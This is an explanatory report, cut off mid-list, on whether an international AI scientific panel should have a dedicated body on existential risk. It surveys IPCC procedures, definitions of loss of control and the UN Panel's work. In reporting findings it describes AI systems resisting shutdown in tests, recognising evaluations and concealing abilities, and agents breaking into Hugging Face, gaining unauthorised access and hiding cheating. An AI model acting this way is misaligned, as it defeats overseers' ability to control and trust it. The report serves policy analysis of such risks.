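# Should an International Scientific Panel Have a Body on Existential Risk from Advanced AI?

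## What scientific panels do, and which risks are meant

A scientific assessment panel is a body of experts that reviews existing research for governments and reports what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has two such efforts. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began after the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025. Both treat catastrophic outcomes as one subject among many. The question is whether a panel of this kind should also contain a body whose only subject is existential risk from advanced AI. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction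 or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### One assessment cycle

Panels like these assess published research and write up their findings for officials, but run no experiments of their own. The IPCC has the most elaborate procedure, and people who design institutions for AI often refer to it. For example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the precedents for an expert commission on frontier AI.

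A cycle starts from a mandate. In the principles that govern its work, the IPCC (2013) gives its role as assessing the scientific, technical and socio-economic information relevant to the risk of human-induced climate change, to its potential impacts, and to options for adaptation and mitigation. Governments are the members, and they take the major decisions in plenary meetings. (The word "panel" is slippery here. In the IPCC it means the governments; the UN Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity.)

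The next step is to set the report's scope. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and governments then decide whether to have the report and agree on its contents, schedule and budget. This step probably matters most for the question of a dedicated body, because the organisers choose authors chapter by chapter, and a subject without a chapter has nobody responsible for covering it.

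Governments and observer organisations then nominate candidates, and the elected bureau of each working group picks the authors. The IPCC has three working groups, standing subdivisions that draft the findings on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation. Each bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of experienced authors and newcomers. Every chapter should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

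The authors use peer-reviewed and internationally available literature as far as possible. They may use unpublished material if they can fully justify it and reviewers can access it. Where a minority view has significant scientific or technical support, they must present it and its arguments. The preference for peer review would be hard to maintain for AI, and the International AI Safety Report does not have one. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report's authors judge sources by their originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views.

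The IPCC puts its drafts through two rounds of review. Experts normally have eight weeks to review the first draft. Governments and experts then have at least another eight weeks to review the revised draft, and each government submits a single set of comments. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot also be its authors. After the report is out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

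What remains is the endorsement, which comes in three strengths:

- **Approval** is for the Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates discuss the text line by line and have to agree on it.
- **Adoption** is for the longer part of the Synthesis Report, the volume that joins up the others. Delegates endorse it section by section.
- **Acceptance** is for the full assessment. Delegates judge it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having argued over each line.

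Delegates must try for consensus throughout. If they fail, the report has to explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Bommasani stresses that the authors do not vote on findings either. They argue until they agree, or express the disagreement in calibrated uncertainty language, which uses fixed words for degrees of likelihood and confidence. This process is slow. He counts six full assessments in 37 years, whereas the UN Panel's mandate calls for a report every year.

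### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

Panels usually work under a rule that their reports must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". For example, a panel could report that some AI systems can recognise a safety test, which makes the results of such tests less reliable, but it could not recommend that governments ban the release of those systems.

The wording varies a little. The IPCC asks for reports that are "neutral with respect to policy", while the resolution that set up the UN Panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), uses the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's members repeat the second phrase in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

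The rule still lets IPCC authors deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that bear on particular policies. By analogy, a body on existential risk could assess what a halt to training the largest AI models would cost, whether inspectors could verify it and how much risk it might remove, but it could not recommend a halt. The rule also does not determine which subjects a panel covers. Whether extinction deserves its own body is a decision about priorities, which governments or panel members make before drafting begins.

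### Three terms

The usual definitions of existential risk come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In 2002, Bostrom described an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2020, Ord described a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover much more than extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which adopts Ord's wording, also includes unrecoverable collapses of society, permanent stagnation and dystopias.

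"Existential" and "extinction" are not synonyms, although people often use them interchangeably in public debate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates five outcomes that people tend to discuss as one: mass mortality, the collapse of states, the destruction of technological civilization, biological extinction and the permanent loss of human control. Civilization could survive a shock to the world economy, and some people could live on even if it didn't. Even extinction is an existential catastrophe only if we assume that humanity's prospects would end with the species.

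A catastrophic risk, defined narrowly, is a risk of very large harm, possibly global, from which recovery remains possible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and includes existential risks as a subset. The narrower definition suits the question of a dedicated body better because it separates catastrophic from existential risks. But when a panel uses "catastrophic" without defining it, readers cannot tell whether it means harms the world would recover from, harms it would not, or both.

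Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared the official definitions and found that they diverge. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which does not imply that the loss is permanent. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is stricter, reserving the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026).

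Stix and colleagues respond by dividing loss of control into three degrees. They based these on twelve scenarios from the literature, which they rated for severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They treat the boundaries between these degrees as approximate.

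The grading helps separate two ideas that are often confused. Loss of control describes how something goes wrong, while "existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad the result is. Either can occur without the other. Bengio's group wrote in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) that an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". An example would be an AI program that nobody can remove from the internet but that does little there.

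### Three cases

Suppose somebody uses an AI system to help design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic kills a tenth of humanity. That is around 800 million people, more than a hundred times the "several million" that some researchers take as the threshold for a catastrophe. It is still not an existential catastrophe by the definitions above, since nine-tenths of humanity survive and could, as far as anyone can tell, rebuild. It also need not involve any loss of control, because the AI system may have done exactly what its user wanted. The pandemic would become existential only if it set off something worse, such as a collapse from which societies never recovered. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for an event or state of affairs that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. A dedicated body would therefore have some reason to look at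 pandemics as a possible route to existential catastrophe, but the hundreds of millions of deaths themselves would be the responsibility of another part of the panel.

A permanent dictatorship that relies on AI might kill comparatively few people, but it would still count as existential because Bostrom's and Ord's definitions include such dystopias. It need not involve loss of control, since the AI systems would be obeying the dictator. A body whose remit was limited to loss of control would therefore not cover this case.

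A dictatorship of this kind would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. Past dictatorships ended, and one that lasted eighty years and then fell would be a recoverable catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why AI might make a dictatorship permanent. Even the worst historical regimes relied on people, which left those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens representation. Because this argument rests on incentives and nobody can observe permanence in advance, assessors could report little more than how strong the mechanism looks.

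The third case, the main subject of that same paper, is a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 percent of US national income has long gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, who then lose much of their influence as consumers and voters. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose out to those that do not. Losing influence in one domain leads to losing it in others, as when companies use new economic power to shape policy. All this could happen without an AI system rebelling or a sudden jump in capability. In the milder version people stay rich but no longer control anything, while in the harsher one AI systems outbid them for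 land and energy, which they can no longer afford. Kulveit and colleagues class the process as existential because they expect it to be global and irreversible.

Whether this belongs with existential risk depends on how one thinks such catastrophes happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord in describing this view because he takes an existential catastrophe to be a single decisive event. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, job losses and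 rights violations have each done moderate damage, and together they leave the world unable to absorb a further shock.

The gradual loss of influence mostly fits the accumulative type. Kasirzadeh's path still ends with a trigger and a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' account requires neither, and economic output could be growing quickly when people's influence becomes impossible to recover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose power step by step. If something interrupts that progress, both scenarios look weaker.

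Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether gradual loss counts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively cede control as well as those in which AI systems actively undermine it, so it seems to cover gradual loss. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their taxonomy because they found it too uncertain to place.

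A body that covers only decisive risk has a fairly clear remit. If it also covers accumulative risk, it has to deal with surveillance, labour markets and disinformation. Other parts of the panel will already be assessing those topics, so someone has to decide which part covers what.

### Severity and timing

None of these definitions contains a date. Existential risk is a category of severity, and the two scales that Stix and colleagues use, severity and persistence, don't specify when an event would happen either. Kasirzadeh draws her two paths against a time axis without units because the timing is uncertain.

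The phrase "long-term" causes much confusion because people use it for existential risk in at least two senses. It can mean that the event, if it happens, is decades away, or that its effects would last a very long time, whenever they start. Human extinction next year would be long-term only in the second sense. A week-long failure of AI-run power grids in 2090 would be long-term only in the first, and a permanent dictatorship that arises in 2090 would be long-term in both. When Ord writes of humanity's "long-term potential", he means what humanity stands to lose, and the loss could happen soon.

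Accumulative scenarios make the phrase "long-term" even harder to use, because their causes may exist today, the final loss may come decades later, and the effects may last indefinitely. So a panel cannot classify existential risk under "long-term issues" rather than "present harms" based on the definition alone. It would need evidence about when sufficiently advanced AI will arrive, and forecasters disagree about that.

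## What the current AI panels are asked to do about extreme risks

Neither of the two international assessments of AI is specifically about existential risk. The UN Panel has a very broad mandate that doesn't single out any risk. The International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope and includes a section on loss of control. Since September 2026, the UN Panel has also had a brief on loss of control, although its July plans did not include one.

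### What the UN resolution allows

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asks the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on "the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence". The Panel's 40 members serve for three years. They present an annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups that the same resolution created. They may also issue thematic briefs (short reports on a single issue) when they think it necessary. The resolution does not specify which risks to cover, so the members may assess the risk of human extinction but do not have to.

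The most useful clause for a dedicated body lets the Panel "establish working groups as needed" and consult outside experts informally. The UN General Assembly set no conditions on the subject, size or number of these groups. On a plain reading, the members could set up a working group on existential risk without going back to governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seems to have expected groups of some kind. At the first meeting, he called the mandate "intentionally broad" and told the members that they would form "focused working groups" within months (UN, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

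Limited funding is a bigger obstacle to a new working group than getting permission to create one. The resolution provides for secretariat support only "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. A new working group would therefore draw on the same members' time and the same donors as the Panel's other work.

In a February 2025 paper, the UN (2025) proposed that the Panel should "conduct horizon scanning" and offer early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies. Negotiators dropped both phrases from the adopted text. This matters because existential risk from AI is largely about systems that nobody has built yet. The Panel can probably still cover that risk, since forecasts, risk models and experiments on today's systems all count as existing research, which it can review. But a government that wanted the Panel to keep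 to present-day harms could point to the adopted wording.

Military AI is the only subject explicitly excluded. The final text applies this limit directly to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. A draft before the UN General Assembly in June 2025 was looser, using "non-military" in its opening paragraph to describe the commitments in the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

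This exclusion puts several of the routes by which AI might cause an existential catastrophe outside the Panel's mandate. The Panel could not assess what happens when AI systems advise nuclear commanders in a crisis, or whether an army could recall an autonomous weapon that malfunctioned. In the United Nations *Preliminary Report*, the members also read the exclusion as covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies insofar as it concerns the military domain. They can therefore assess misuse by terrorists and other private actors, but not state weapons programmes. A working group inside the UN Panel would be bound by the same exclusion, which only the General Assembly could lift.

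### The members and the United States' objection

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. According to the Inquirer, Guterres said that they came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. The Assembly had allowed at most two members of any one nationality or affiliation, barred UN employees, and required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The first two are Bengio, from Canada, and the journalist Maria Ressa, from the Philippines.

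The United States objected. According to the Inquirer, its representative, Lovelace, said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the Trump administration was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Six months earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote.

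Neither of these complaints is about extreme risks. The first also seems somewhat misdirected, because the Panel has no authority over AI that anyone could cede to it: it writes reports and cannot set rules. All the same, the objection could matter a great deal in practice. By the figures in the United Nations *Preliminary Report*, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025. The same report notes that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. An assessment of the most advanced systems needs cooperation from American companies, and their government's hostility won't make that easier to get. (Two of the 40 members are from the United States, as many as from China, but they don't represent Washington.)

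Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that international scientific panels depend on a fragile balance. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He argues that an institution that fails to strike this balance loses its authority and declines. If he is right, a dedicated body on existential risk would need support from more than the few countries that build frontier AI, even if the Panel could legally create it alone.

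### A report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its members had first met in March, and in about three months they held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online. The two rounds of review for an IPCC draft normally take at least sixteen weeks, longer than the Panel had for the entire report.

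In the United Nations text, the members describe the report as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts. They claim "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, so no member has to endorse every point. They also write that they tried to cover only some of the most pressing risks. Omissions are therefore hard to interpret, because the members may have judged a subject less pressing, run out of time, or failed to agree on it.

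The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor, for money and help in kind. It gives no amounts but writes that the Panel could not have done its work without them.

### What the July report has on catastrophe and control

The words "existential" and "extinction" do not seem to occur in the 58-page United Nations report, and "catastrophic" occurs twice. In the executive summary, the members write that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They then give examples of what inexperienced people might do with advanced AI, including fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, financial manipulation and misuse of biotechnology. A pandemic would clearly be a catastrophe and a wave of fraud normally would not, so the reader cannot tell how bad an outcome has to be before the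 members call it catastrophic.

The second use comes at the end of a passage on AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. The members argue that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to keep up, so that society does not build and deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". This is quite close to a recommendation, although the panel is supposed to be non-prescriptive.

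The report's summary states that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that science offers no guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can recognise a test and produce misleading results. According to the report, the risk of losing control grows as developers give systems more freedom to act. Existing oversight does not reliably detect a model that conceals its abilities or aims, so such a model could pass the evaluations meant to catch it. Developers also use AI to write much of the code for the next generation of AI, which may speed up progress and leave people trying to control systems that could eventually outsmart them.

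This outlines the standard argument for taking loss of control seriously, but the evidence behind it is fairly thin. The main paragraph on loss of control in the United Nations report has no citations, which is odd for a document meant to synthesise research. For the claim that methods of retaining control remain underdeveloped, the members cite a single paper from 2015, which predates modern language models. The statement that AI developers generate 75 percent of their new code with AI rests on one blog post by the chief executive of Google. The claims may still be correct, and the report cites more recent work on deception and on models that recognise when they are being tested. But the references would give a government official little help in checking the case for loss of control.

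The report also does not define loss of control or include a scale for its severity, so the term would cover both an agent that ignores an instruction and an AI system that nobody can ever shut down.

The findings fall under seven domains, and material that bears on extreme outcomes turns up in five of them:

| Domain | What it contains on extreme outcomes |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | A long-term trajectory with self-improving agents and exponential acceleration |
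| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | Nothing directly |
| Economic implications | A scenario in which AI automates all work and labour's share of income falls towards zero |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Deception, loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, possible help for private actors with biological weapons |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Mass surveillance, and a risk of authoritarianism from concentrated computing power and data |
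| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Nothing directly, although it covers deaths linked to chatbots |
| Management, governance and reliability | The lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems |

Parts of the pandemic, the permanent dictatorship and the gradual loss of human influence described earlier appear in this table, but the members do not examine how any of them might ultimately turn out. The economic scenario is the clearest example. The United Nations report cites a study in which wages collapse once AI automates about 80 percent of tasks. Labour's share of income drops from around 60 percent towards zero, while output rises roughly tenfold. Kulveit and colleagues start from much the same possibility and ask whether people who no longer earn wages would keep any power over governments and companies. The Panel's members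 present it as one extreme in a range of growth forecasts and then discuss who gets the money. Similarly, they warn that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture", but they don't consider whether it might be permanent.

An economist writing about productivity has no particular reason to discuss the end of human self-government. But under the present structure, nobody is responsible for combining the experts' separate work.

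### Gaps and plans

At the end of the report, the members list areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether gains in productivity on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies
- what AI will do to labour markets
- how far AI helps non-state actors to misuse chemical and biological technologies
- the environmental effects of AI over its full life cycle
- the effects of the global supply chain for AI
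- how well instruments of governance work in practice
- the effects of AI on individuals and on society over time

Only the third item deals with mass death. The members write that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered pathogens, but that the size of this risk and the conditions under which it could lead to an intentional pandemic "remain poorly understood".

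The list omits loss of control, even though the members say elsewhere in the United Nations report that keeping agents controllable as their abilities grow is an unsolved problem. They present the list as a set of examples, so the omission may not mean much. Still, such lists influence what funders and researchers do next, and a dedicated body would probably have put loss of control near the top.

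The members planned thematic briefs with a similar emphasis. The topics were the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments, with possible briefs on uses of AI in space, quantum technology, law and financial markets. They did not list loss of control, though they left the list open to "pressing issues as they arise".

The co-chairs went further than the report when they spoke for themselves. In the press release for the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa spoke of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species". The report does not discuss a danger to the species, so the co-chairs appear to hold stronger views than the 40 members were ready to sign together,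 at least after three months. This is normal for a consensus document, but it means that governments heard about the most severe risk from a press release and not from the assessment.

### The International AI Safety Report

The other assessment has no UN mandate. It began at the Bletchley summit, where governments backed a shared review of the science of advanced AI. An interim edition followed in May 2024, and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About thirty countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, and the British government provides the secretariat. The writers have the final say over the text, so governments do not approve it line by line, as they do at the IPCC.

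The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of tasks. Its 2026 edition focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of their capabilities, and sorts them into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Loss of control has its own section under malfunctions, so some authors have to cover it in each edition. That is a large part of what advocates of a dedicated body want.

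According to that section, current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would let them escape human control. The section reports that experts disagree widely about how likely future systems are to do so. Some consider the scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. The worst outcomes that some experts take seriously include human extinction. The section takes no position on this disagreement and gives no probability of extinction.

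Bengio has pointed to agents as the main change between the two full editions. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026) summarises a February session where he described systems that run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which allows less human oversight.

The two assessments overlap considerably. Bengio is involved in both, and the UN Panel's report cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times, including for the claim that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear. They differ mainly in how they treat extreme risks. The Safety Report defines loss of control, has a section on it and explicitly mentions extinction, while the UN Panel had done none of these as of July 2026. However, the UN Panel reports to all the world's governments, and the Safety Report has only an informal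 connection to most of them.

### The September brief on loss of control

Less than twelve weeks after the *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief deals with an incident from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

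Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents, gained internet and administrator access without permission, and concealed their attempts to cheat on the evaluation.

The brief is relevant to extreme risks because it explains why such behaviour could get worse. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the main passages. An AI system may fail because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and developers can often fix this by making the system more competent. It may also fail because its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, which researchers call misalignment. Making a misaligned system more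 competent does not help and can make matters worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The members class the Hugging Face incident as misalignment. If they are right, ordinary progress in AI will not remove the problem by itself.

The press release that accompanied the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. The more obvious one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards lag behind capabilities. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better security would address the first problem, but it might not work against agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them.

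Bengio adds in the same release that the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long linked to loss of control. The agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, they were capable enough to pursue it, and their surroundings let them do so. He stresses that this happened in a real system, not in a laboratory. This is a weaker claim than saying that people lost control of AI, since people did stop the agents. The Panel's point is that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

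The brief also defines loss of control, which the July report had left undefined. The term applies when people have no reliable way to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This definition is broader than the Safety Report's, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, the Panel's definition could cover everything from a deviation that engineers contain within days to a permanent loss of control. Governments would therefore learn rather little about the risk of extinction from a finding that the risk of "loss of control" has increased.

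The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separate what the incident shows from where similar mechanisms might lead. They say they do not predict a severe loss of control, but they also do not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is probably the right approach. It also answers one doubt about the mandate, because the members evidently believe that "existing research" leaves them room to discuss how more capable systems might behave. UN officials had no power to object, because the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the findings need no UN approval.

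The brief offers evidence both for and against a dedicated body. A general panel with no special unit took up loss of control within weeks of a major incident, before any of the subjects on its own list. But the members had already described the underlying problem in July and had planned briefs on other subjects, so it is hard to say whether they would have written this one in 2026 without the incident involving agents at OpenAI. A brief on misaligned agents also does not cover the dictatorship or the gradual loss of human influence, and neither is likely to begin with an event as visible as a break-in.

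The Scientific Advisory Board, a separate UN group of scientists, raised the subject before the Panel did. In March 2026 it warned in the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* that deception by AI can result in loss of control and "could pose significant global risks".

Governments reacted on the day the Panel's brief came out. dpa-AFX reported that twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the General Assembly that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", and indicated that an independent supervisory body is needed. Guterres supported the brief and urged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel. He also took note of a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain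 capability thresholds. Unlike a scientific panel, such an institution would supervise AI as well as assess it, but it would presumably need advice on where the thresholds are.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to deliver its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, which it expects to take place in New York in May 2027. The Panel's members have offered to take on new tasks that governments set them, so governments could use the Dialogue to request regular work on extreme risks. At the session that opens in September 2027, the UN General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. In that review, governments could write a dedicated body into the mandate or lift the military exclusion, but they could also end the Panel.

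## Forms a dedicated body could take, and who has proposed them

Between 2023 and 2025, expert groups proposed at least five international bodies to assess the risks of advanced AI. None would focus only on existential risk. The closest would track progress towards human-level AI, or report every year on the risks of the most capable systems, with existential risk as one topic among several. Supporters of a dedicated body would have to narrow one of these plans and choose a form for it.

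### Five forms

The simplest option is a standing working group inside a panel. The same people would draft the same part of every annual report and build up knowledge from year to year. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the IPCC's three working groups are fixed, while IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, forms and dissolves groups according to demand.

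An advisory committee would sit outside the panel and give it advice, which the panel could ignore. The committee would therefore be weaker than a working group, but it could include people whose presence on the panel would look like a conflict of interest, such as employees of AI companies.

A panel could also address the subject once, in a brief or a special report. The UN Panel did roughly this in September 2026 with its thematic brief on loss of control. A special report would be a full assessment of one question, with its own authors and review. But after one-off work, the authors disperse. Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that progress in estimating AI risks depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update the estimates over time, which a brief cannot do.

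A separate panel would have its own mandate, members and budget. The International AI Safety Report works roughly this way, although it covers many other risks. An older example is the UN's Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments give the committee data, request reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text.

A monitoring unit would publish little most of the time. It would follow a few indicators and report when one crossed a threshold set in advance, much as astronomers issue warnings about asteroids. The UN already uses thresholds for hunger. As Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University explains in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), analysts place food insecurity on a five-level scale, and crossing a certain level can trigger intervention.

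| Form | Who commissions the work | Who approves the text | Speed | Access to company information | Ease of abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing working group | The panel's members | The group, then the whole panel | Months, usually tied to the annual report | Whatever companies volunteer | Easy: the members can dissolve it |
| Advisory committee | The panel's members | The committee, but the panel decides what to use | Weeks or months | Possibly good, if company staff or government testers belong to it | Very easy: the panel can stop asking for advice |
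| Thematic brief or special report | The panel's members for a brief, probably governments for a special report | The whole panel, and governments too if the rules require it | Weeks for a brief, a year or more for a special report | Public material, plus answers to specific requests | Nothing to abolish |
| Separate panel | Governments or a host organisation | Its own authors, unless governments insist on approval | About a year per report | Depends on the host, and best if the host tests AI models itself | Hard while the mandate lasts, though donors can withdraw |
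| Monitoring unit | Whoever sets the threshold | The unit's head, ideally without further approval | Days or weeks | Needs regular data and is of little use without them | Depends on whether a panel or a treaty created it |

Many of these entries are estimates, since nobody has tried all five forms on AI. Still, the forms a panel could create on its own authority are also the ones it could most easily drop. A separate panel is harder to end because governments have to agree to set it up.

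The monitoring unit would need an indicator that changes long before any harm from AI, because nobody could use a warning that came after an existential catastrophe. Famine analysts, by contrast, can measure how many people are already going hungry. The easiest indicator to measure is probably the number of calculations a company uses to train a model. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals that would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. More calculations usually make a model more capable, but not always, and any fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more informative, but the unit would then need test results that mostly belong to the companies.

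### What the proposals would cover

The oldest of the five plans is the Commission on Frontier AI, which Ho and colleagues described in 2023. It would be an intergovernmental body that builds expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Its topics could include sustainable development, the effects of regulation on innovation, the distribution of benefits and the dangerous uses of powerful models. Ho and colleagues mention extinction only in a footnote, as an example of a question on which experts disagree.

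Part of their reasoning nevertheless supports a dedicated body. They argue that some problems may require international action before the risks materialise, and that governments can hardly prepare while experts have no agreed account of where AI is heading. They also propose that the commission write a conceptual framework, as IPBES did, to help researchers from different fields combine their work. A body on existential risk could start with such a framework, for instance by agreeing on a definition of loss of control before debating its probability.

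Ho and colleagues were not sure that the commission they proposed would work. It would have little research to assess, whereas the latest IPCC assessment at the time drew on 14,000 papers. Governments would also try to influence it, and AI has no established discipline like climate science to help it withstand that pressure. Ho and colleagues concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that less formal advisory panels might be better suited to the pace of AI. Their reasoning supports the advisory committee as much as the commission.

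The UN's own plan is broader still. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended the panel that governments later created. It proposed an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and thematic working groups that could bring in additional members. The recommendation doesn't mention existential risk. The panel would publish quarterly research digests on how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and improving health, education and the environment. Reports on emerging risks would have no fixed schedule, and the panel would decide when to issue them.

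Pouget and colleagues drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They concluded that no single institution could do everything governments wanted. In their view, a narrow report on advanced AI would frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology, including China, France and many poorer states. A broad report would be slower and would give governments more to argue about.

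They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved in the drafting, as at the IPCC. A separate organisation would publish the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, and independent academics would have editorial control. Among the five plans, this second report is the closest to a separate panel on existential risk, but the risks of advanced AI also include misuse and harms to society that the world would survive. A summary on the OECD's AI website, *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, narrows the subject to "the extreme risks associated with powerful AI systems", which is still wider than existential risk.

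The difficulty was finding a host. Pouget and colleagues rated the network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. They judged them on competence, independence, resistance to political disputes, and global inclusiveness:

- The institutes were the least likely to be disrupted by political disputes, but the weakest on inclusiveness.
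- The OECD was the most competent, but mixed on everything else.
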